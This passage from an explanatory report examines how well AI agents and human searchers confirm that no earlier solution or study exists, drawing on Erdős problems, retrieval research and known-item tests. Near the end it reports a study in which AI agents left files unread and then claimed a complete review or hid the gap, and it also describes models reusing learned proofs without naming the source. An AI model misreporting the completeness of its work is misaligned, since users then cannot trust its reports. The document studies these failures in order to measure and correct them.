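By June 2026, according to the slides *Reading the Erdős Testbed*, the record had changed to classify contributions by the AI's role, such as working alone or building on the literature.

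### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

The most detailed evidence comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that were then open. Its built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these:

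- 137 were wrong.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask.
- 13 correctly answered the intended question, or part of it.

Nine of the 13 had earlier solutions. Aletheia found five of these in the literature. It worked out the other four itself, and people then discovered that someone else had already solved them. The remaining four answers seemed to be new, but two of them solved only part of a problem.

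The team at one point counted nine new solutions. The number fell as they checked the literature, consulted outside experts and published the paper. Every reduction was due to earlier work rather than a mathematical error. The longest and hardest step was finding out whether the solutions already existed and whether they answered the intended question.

One of the precedents was on the site that had supplied the problems. After the paper appeared, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia's answer to part of problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted on the page for problem 367 on 20 November 2025. The two pages contain almost the same question. Feng and colleagues found from Aletheia's logs that it had never opened the page for 367. The comment was also too recent to be in the training data, so Aletheia had evidently rediscovered the construction.

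Problem 397 is a clearer case of two AI efforts missing the same source. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later found the same one. People noticed only afterward that the problem was nearly identical to one from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Cases like this are weaker evidence about searching than they seem, because a system asked to solve a problem can succeed without looking for an earlier solution. Bubeck and colleagues describe how two researchers asked GPT-5 to solve a problem about error-correcting codes. It eventually gave them a proof identical to one the mathematician Noga Alon had posted nearly three years earlier, but it did not mention Alon. Later, people who knew about Alon's paper asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the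 problem. They did not tell the model about the paper, but it named it.

A model may also have learned a proof in training and be unable to identify its source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They suspect it in problem 1089, where Aletheia's log contains repeated references to the sequel to the paper with the solution, but none to the paper itself. An AI can therefore have learned a solution and still report that no solution has been published.

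### How often the first sweep missed a solution

Aletheia's finds provide a check on GPT-5's earlier sweep. They included solutions to problems 333, 591, 705 and 992, all of which had been in the literature for more than a decade. GPT-5 had found solutions to problems numbered as high as 1079, so these four were very probably on the list when it searched. If so, GPT-5 missed all four and found only 10 of at least 14 existing solutions, a miss rate of at least 29%.

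The true miss rate may be much higher. In 2026 Scientific American reported that about 100 problems had moved to "solved", mostly through literature searches. It's unclear how many of those solutions GPT-5 had a chance to find in October.

The overlap between the two sweeps cannot be used to estimate what both missed, because their lists of finds could not overlap. When Aletheia ran, Bloom's site no longer listed as open the ten problems for which GPT-5 had found solutions, so Aletheia did not search for them.

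Even with a miss rate of 29%, an empty search can be fairly reassuring if few of the problems have published solutions. Before the sweep, about 695 problems were labelled open, but at least 14 of them (2%) had published solutions. Afterwards, this was true of at least 4 of the remaining 685 (0.6%), so most of the confidence that a problem is open comes from the low starting rate.

The starting figure is much higher for a problem that an AI has just solved. Of the nine solutions that Feng and colleagues once thought were new, five lost that status because of earlier work. If the chance that an earlier solution exists is five in nine, and a search misses 29% of existing solutions, the chance that one exists is still about 26% after a search finds nothing. Nine is a small sample, but a high figure makes sense because a problem that an AI can solve easily may also have been easy for a mathematician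 decades ago. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than hard.

A second tool did correct some mistakes. People on social media briefly believed that GPT-5.2 Pro had produced the first solution to problem 333. The DeepMind team could correct this quickly because Aletheia had already found the solution in a 1977 paper that Erdős co-wrote.

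### What hid the earlier work

Many of the earlier authors didn't know that they were answering Erdős, and some couldn't have known or cited his problem because he hadn't posed it yet. The 1977 paper predates problem 333, and a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall includes a counterexample to problem 707 as a passing example, decades before Erdős posed it. Searching for the site's problem numbers doesn't help either, because they didn't exist before Bloom made the list.

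Other solutions were in passing remarks. A 1981 paper settles problem 1089 in a remark, and its authors seem not to have noticed the connection to Erdős. Christian Pommerenke knew of problem 1043, since his 1961 paper solves several problems from the same list. But he dealt with this one in a brief comment between two theorems, and even the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, overlooked it. Most of the work behind the comment was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

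Different vocabulary can hide a solution even when it is the main theorem of a paper. Problem 515 is whether a certain integral stays finite along some path to infinity, for a broad class of functions. The solution follows from a more general theorem about subharmonic functions, in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so a search for the problem's words or formula would probably miss it. GPT-5 found the connection, and later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

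Sometimes the searcher has to supply a step of the argument. A partial result on problem 750 required a large independent set, meaning a set of points in a network with no links between them. GPT-5 found a paper proving that almost all the points in any finite part of the network can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group is therefore an independent set containing nearly half the points or more, which is large enough for the result. The paper does not state this conclusion, so GPT-5 had to work it out.

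Some earlier work never appeared in a journal. A 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer contains essentially the construction that Aletheia used for problem 659, although the post leaves one case unchecked. The source for problem 397 was a competition question, and few people searching research papers would think to check competitions too.

All of these items would be hard for almost any searcher to find, so joint misses are expected even if the tools work separately. A flawed question can also mislead every searcher. Problem 75 appeared on the site as Erdős had written it in a 1995 paper, but he had misstated it there and gave the correct version in two other papers.

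### Unsolved or not found

These cases show that AI tools sometimes miss the same solutions, but not how often. People post empty searches voluntarily, often for problems that already interest them. If three tools find nothing on a problem that is still open, they may all have been right or all have missed a proof that nobody else has found.

Feng and colleagues think it plausible that mathematicians had already found all of their AI solutions that still seem new, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but never published them because they seemed too unimportant. A literature search could not find such unpublished proofs.

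The history of a problem is sometimes better evidence that no earlier solution exists than another empty search. In January 2026 Tao wrote that in most earlier cases where AI had solved an Erdős problem, someone later found a solution in the literature. Problem 728, which AI had recently solved, was different because Erdős had misstated it, and mathematicians had reconstructed what he probably meant only in the previous few months. That left little time for anyone to publish a solution to the new version, which made the absence of earlier work easier to believe. Still, Kevin Barreto, who helped produce the solution and is one of Feng's coauthors, said the AI's argument closely followed older work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

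The tools in these examples date from late 2025. Current models may miss fewer solutions, but they also solve more problems, so there are more claims of novelty to check. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, chose 68 open Erdős problems in August 2026 as a test for AI models, and people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by the end of October. The training data of the models tested ended in June or earlier, before any of the known solutions appeared, so the models cannot have learned those solutions in training. They could still have learned older solutions that nobody has yet connected with these problems.

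## Making the second search fail differently

The earlier solutions to Erdős problems that searchers missed were in such different places that no single change to a search would have found them all. How much a second search adds depends on whether it changes the part of the first search that failed.

| Change to the second search | Shared misses it can reduce | Evidence of a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Another run | Random slips in querying, reading and selecting | Measured, usually small |
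| Another model | One model's habits in wording queries and judging results | Measured mainly for screening |
| Another wording or language | Items described in unexpected terms | Mixed for wording, theoretical for language |
| Another retriever | Items that one ranking method places too low | Measured, small to large |
| Another index | Items that the first index lacks | Measured, sometimes large |
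| Following citations | Items described in unexpected terms | Measured, very variable |
| Asking specialists | Unpublished and unindexed work | Measured, very variable |
| A human searcher | Errors that AI models share, and material they cannot open | Measured for screening, theoretical for whole searches |

### Changes within the same index

More searching by the same system mostly returns the same items. In *MetaSyn* (2026), a test of AI agents on published meta-analyses, one agent made 13 retrieval calls per topic at 20 articles per call, but the 260 results contained only about 48 different articles. A fresh run can correct a random error, but the two GPT-5.4 runs in the gaze review shared most of their misses.

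Different models word their queries differently. *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of agents that search for academic papers, found that GPT's queries averaged 3.0 words and Gemini's 5.0. Even so, on some questions none of the systems found a relevant paper.

Rewording the query has a mixed record. In ScholarCatalyst, rewritten questions did little to help the retriever. Searching in another language should help in theory, because an English query shares few words with a German paper like the one behind problem 1043.

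The largest measured gains within one index come from changing the retriever. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) describes a system for answering biomedical questions. Across 3,986 questions, a retriever that matches words found 80.6% of the relevant documents, and one that compares meanings found about 83%. Together they found 99.3%, compared with about 96.7% if their misses had been independent, so they tended to miss different documents. Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could safely assume this negative correlation in advance.

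Their caution still makes sense, because the gain can be much smaller. *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (2026) reports that, in searches for relevant earlier court cases, adding a retriever that compares meanings raised recall from 57.8% to 64.9%. When that retriever processed only a short part of each judgment, recall rose by just one percentage point.

A second searcher can be useful even if it finds slightly less than the first. *Re:CAP* (2026) describes a tool for auditing what retrieval systems can reach. On a collection of COVID-19 research, the tool found slightly fewer relevant items than an ordinary keyword search. But 21.2% of the relevant items it found were missing from the top 500 results of keyword, meaning-based and hybrid searches combined.

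A system that merges the lists from several searches can easily lose an item that only one search found. A common method gives each item points for every list it appears on, so items found repeatedly rise to the top. *DetouR* (2026) compared this with taking items from each list in turn. In 18.6% of cases on one set of questions and 13.9% on another, the points method dropped a relevant passage that the simpler method kept. Someone checking an absence claim should therefore look closely at items that only one search found.

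Many retrievers can also fail together if they all start from the same information. In *MUSES*, Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) used a researcher's past papers to try to predict which works that person would use next. They pooled the top 100 results of 24 ranking methods. For works the researcher had not cited before, the pool still contained no correct result in 36% to 58% of cases, depending on how they defined a correct result. Adding the title of the researcher's next paper improved all three methods they tried it with. Predicting someone's reading is harder than checking an absence claim, but the result suggests that a better description of the item may help more than another ranking method.

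### Changes that reach other material

Reviewers have long supplemented database searches with other methods. Cooper, Booth and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of results of empirical studies of supplementary search techniques*, collected 35 studies of these methods. One of the clearest results is from Hopewell and colleagues, who compared searching MEDLINE with reading journals page by page. Of 714 trials, 369 turned up only through reading the journals and 32 only through searching MEDLINE. MEDLINE had no record of 252 of the 369, so no query could have found them. The other 117 were in MEDLINE, but the search missed them.

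The number of studies that other sources add is less predictable. Of 29 reviews that reported what they found in trial registers, 15 had found at least one relevant study. In another sample, only 4 of 80 Cochrane reviews included studies found by searching registers. Godin and colleagues spent about 17 to 19 hours searching the web and added 15 reports to their review.

Following citations avoids the vocabulary problem, because a paper can cite another without using the same terms. The yield varies enormously. Hinde and colleagues found 76 relevant studies among 4,529 citations, while Wright and colleagues screened 4,161 records to find one. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* (Rajit, Du and colleagues, 2025) simulated automatic citation searches for 27 reviews, starting from background papers rather than from studies the reviews had included. Median recall was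 36%, too low to replace an ordinary search. The simulation could not show how many new studies citation searching would add, because it treated the original reviews as complete. Following citations also fails when authors did not know of each other's work, as with many of the Erdős solutions.

Specialists may know of work that no index contains. McManus and colleagues obtained 23 of the 75 references in their review by contacting specialists. Hetherington and colleagues wrote to 42,000 obstetricians and paediatricians and learned of 481 unpublished trials. But few people may answer, and some do not report their own trials even when asked. Reveiz and colleagues contacted 525 authors, received 40 replies, and identified 10 unpublished trials. The lack of a reply from the other 485 would be very weak evidence that no more trials existed.

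A human searcher can visit a library, read a scanned page or open a paper behind a paywall. The evidence on whether people and AI models miss different things is mixed and comes mainly from screening.

Many reviewers skip these extra methods. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* examined reviews of social policy and related subjects. More than half had not searched any journals by hand, 62% had not looked for later papers that cited the included studies, and a quarter did not report contacting experts. The Campbell guide *Searching for studies* particularly recommends hand searching when a topic has no standard terms, and following citations in both directions when a topic is hard to search.

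### Testing searchers on known items

A known-item test measures how much two searchers still miss together. It has five steps:

1. Collect relevant items by a route that neither search uses, such as specialists' recommendations or a page-by-page reading of a few journals.
2. Hide the items from both searchers and from anyone who writes their queries.
3. Have each searcher look for the items separately, with the same tools and time limits as in the real search.
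4. Count how many items each searcher finds and how many both miss.
5. Divide the number that both miss by the total, and calculate a confidence interval.

With AI searchers, hiding the items also requires starting new sessions with memory turned off. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's memory was on during earlier testing, so their comparison may not have been fully controlled.

*A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to run such a test in a database. The tester joins the identification numbers of the known papers with "OR", then uses "AND" to combine that query with the real one. The results are the known papers that the real query finds.

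They advise removing known papers that the database lacks. This is sensible for judging a query but wrong for judging a claim that something is absent from the whole literature. Suppose a database holds 27 of 30 known papers and a query finds 26. The query found 96% of the known papers in the database, but only 87% of all the known papers. The three papers that the database lacks are the best evidence of its blind spot.

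These tests are rare in published reviews. Lagisz and colleagues looked at 100 systematic reviews from many fields and 100 Cochrane protocols, all from 2022, and found one mention of such a test in each group.

### An example with 30 items

Suppose an AI agent and a librarian each look for 30 known trials. The agent finds 25, the librarian finds 24, and 21 are on both lists. Together they find 28 and miss 2, so the joint miss rate is 2/30, or 6.7%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 22.1%.

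Now both search for a trial that has a 50% chance of existing, and both find nothing. With a joint miss rate of 6.7%, the chance that the trial exists falls to about 6%. If the miss rate were at the top of its confidence interval, that chance would be 18%. *Systematic review identifies six metrics and one method* (2018), which examined 50 studies of search effectiveness, recommends confidence intervals for this reason.

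Finding no joint misses in 30 items still leaves considerable doubt about the true joint miss rate, *j*. If the items are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *j*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *j* is 9.5%, so the result is compatible with a rate of nearly 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of items approximates this upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 items with no joint misses.

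When a question is so natural that the item has a 90% prior probability of existing, a joint miss rate of 9.5% still leaves a 46% chance that it exists after two empty searches. A perfect score on 30 test items therefore cannot establish that the item is absent.

These calculations assume that the test items are as hard to find as the item in question. Famous papers are usually much easier to find because they are in most indexes, many pages discuss them, and an AI model may be able to name them from its training alone. In the earlier example with easy and hard papers, a searcher missed 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. If all 30 test items were easy, two searchers would have a 93% chance of finding every one between them, but they would still both miss a hard paper 64% of the time.

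Yang and colleagues' comparison showed that systems find fewer papers when the descriptions of them are vague. A test question that repeats words from a paper's title may therefore measure little more than the ability to match those words.

Papers that an earlier search missed can serve as harder test items. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine learning models, reports 41 records that searching databases alone would have missed, even though the database search returned 126,244 records. Such papers are more like the unknown paper that could refute a claim of absence, although someone did find them.

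### One thorough search or two

A second search may be a poor use of time if the first was careless. In a study reviewed by Cooper and colleagues, Adams and colleagues found 18% of randomised trials with a standard MEDLINE search and 52% with a skilled one. Two standard searches would together have found only 33%, even if they had missed trials independently.

AI searches show something similar. In *MetaSyn*, a single query that returned 200 articles found 91% of the relevant ones on a sample of 12 topics. The agent that made 13 calls, each for 20 articles, found 76% and used more than twice as much text. But the two systems kept only about 36% of the relevant articles in their final selections, so better searching alone would not have solved their main problem. In the court cases, adjusting how the keyword retriever treats long documents raised its recall from 57% to 63%, almost as much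 as adding a different retriever did.

An information specialist can also review the search strategy before anyone runs it, using a standard checklist called PRESS. Someone reviewing the hexamethonium search might have noticed that it did not cover the 1950s or use the heading "Methonium Compounds". Correcting those faults would have taken far less work than a full second search. But Lagisz and colleagues point out that expert review is subjective. It can establish whether a search followed good practice, but it gives no miss rate, so they recommend a known-item test as well.

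A second search can help because even skilled searchers have blind spots. A thorough searcher can still misunderstand the question, trust an incomplete index or overlook a paper late in the day. Rereading the search strategy does not reveal these mistakes. A second person who searches without seeing the first person's results may catch them, and comparing the two lists of results can also expose a weak first search.

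Whether to improve the first search or add a second depends partly on how correlated their errors are. Suppose one searcher misses 20% of relevant items, and extra effort could cut that to 10%. If a second searcher also misses 20%, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% of items. With a correlation of 0.375, both would miss 10%, the same as after improving the first search. Adding the second search is therefore better only if the correlation is below 0.375. In the gaze review, the correlation was 0.68 for a repeated GPT-5.4 run and 0.17 for GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3. If whole searches behaved similarly, improving the first search would be better than repeating it, but adding a search by a different model would be better still.

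This comparison leaves out cost and blind spots. If both searchers would use the same incomplete index, the money is better spent on another source. Expert review is most useful early, when the query is easy to change. A second search becomes more worthwhile once the obvious faults are fixed, particularly if a false claim of absence would have serious consequences.

### Reading everything

Reading every item in a closed body of sources avoids the problem of choosing search terms. This is often the best choice for a single archive or a few hundred files, where someone can compare a list of the items with a log of what the reader opened.

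Even page-by-page reading found only 94% of the trials in Adams and colleagues' study. Readers missed the rest because they were tired or because the details were buried in the articles. A second reader can reduce errors from fatigue, but both readers may overlook a detail in an unlikely place.

AI agents often stop before reading everything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as a software repository or a collection of proofs, each small enough to fit in the model's working context. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the agent read one distinctive line in it. Agents read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs.

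The researchers had planted defects in the files, which made this a known-item test as well. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents reported 83% of defects when all the evidence had reached them, and less than 2% otherwise. Anyone relying on an AI reader should therefore check the log for unopened files. They should also plant a few test items, because agents missed 17% of defects even when they had received all the evidence.

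### When an AI should answer "unknown"

An AI searcher must also judge what its empty result justifies. The three small models that Min and colleagues tested in August 2026 sometimes said "no" too readily and sometimes withheld a justified "no", and reducing one error often increased the other. After the rule was explained to it, Qwen3.5-9B gave an unjustified "no" in 27% of cases and wrongly withheld a justified one in 13%. Asking it to check its answer cut the rate of unjustified "no" answers to 9% but raised the rate of wrongly withheld ones to 42%.

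Min and colleagues repeated the test with real lists of conference papers and real drug labels. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right answer for every complete list of conference papers. It was right 98% of the time when the list covered only one of the two collections in the question. But when the list contained only some titles from both collections, it correctly answered "unknown" just 28% of the time. On these partial lists, Qwen was right 67% of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 3%.

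To find out where the reasoning failed, Min and colleagues asked the models to state the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence and then a verdict. The models most often made their first mistake when describing coverage. This suggests that a search system should record coverage from its logs instead of leaving the model to infer it from a list of results.

A coverage figure can still mislead if it counts only what the system already knows about. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents fill in a shared table. For a question about the swimmer Michael Phelps's individual medals, the table reached 100% coverage when every cell in its 16 rows was full, but the agents' own reports implied about 31 medal events. The system detected the difference and sent agents to search again, and the table grew to 35 rows. Even then, it scored only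 28 out of 100 on a measure that required every cell in a row to be correct.

Comparison with the expected number of events revealed the gap. A claim of absence usually has no such number to check against, so a system that reports "100% complete" after finding nothing may have finished only its own list of tasks.

### How to report an absence claim

A useful report lets readers see where the search could have failed. In Flynt's test, an agent must check a set of places before it may say that something did not happen. Human searchers can also list in advance the places they must check. Failed lookups and outdated sources also belong in the report. Song recommends that an AI agent name any necessary source that is unavailable and either withhold the conclusion or refer the question to a person.

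The invented report below uses the test result from the example with 30 trials.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | We found no randomised trial of drug D for chronic cough in adults. |
| Scope | Trials published or registered between 1 January 1990 and 31 October 2026. |
| Search dates | 2 and 3 November 2026. |
| Searchers | An AI agent and a librarian, neither of whom saw the other's results before finishing. |
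| Indexes | Both searched PubMed. The agent also used a web search tool whose index its maker does not disclose. The librarian also searched Embase and a trial register. |
| Queries | The drug's generic name, brand names and development code, each combined with "cough" and four related terms. The exact queries and logs are attached. |
| Failed lookups | Two conference websites did not load, so we did not search their abstracts. |
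| Known-item test | We used 30 trials of similar drugs, collected from specialists. The agent missed 5, the librarian missed 6, and both missed the same 2 (6.7%, 95% interval 0.8% to 22.1%). |
| Shared components | PubMed, the list of drug names and the use of English search terms. |
| Not covered | Unpublished trials, theses that exist only on paper, and trials described only in other languages. |
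| Conclusion | If the chance that such a trial existed was 20% before we searched, it is now about 2%, or up to 5% at the top of the test's interval. The chance is higher if the trial is harder to find than our test items. |
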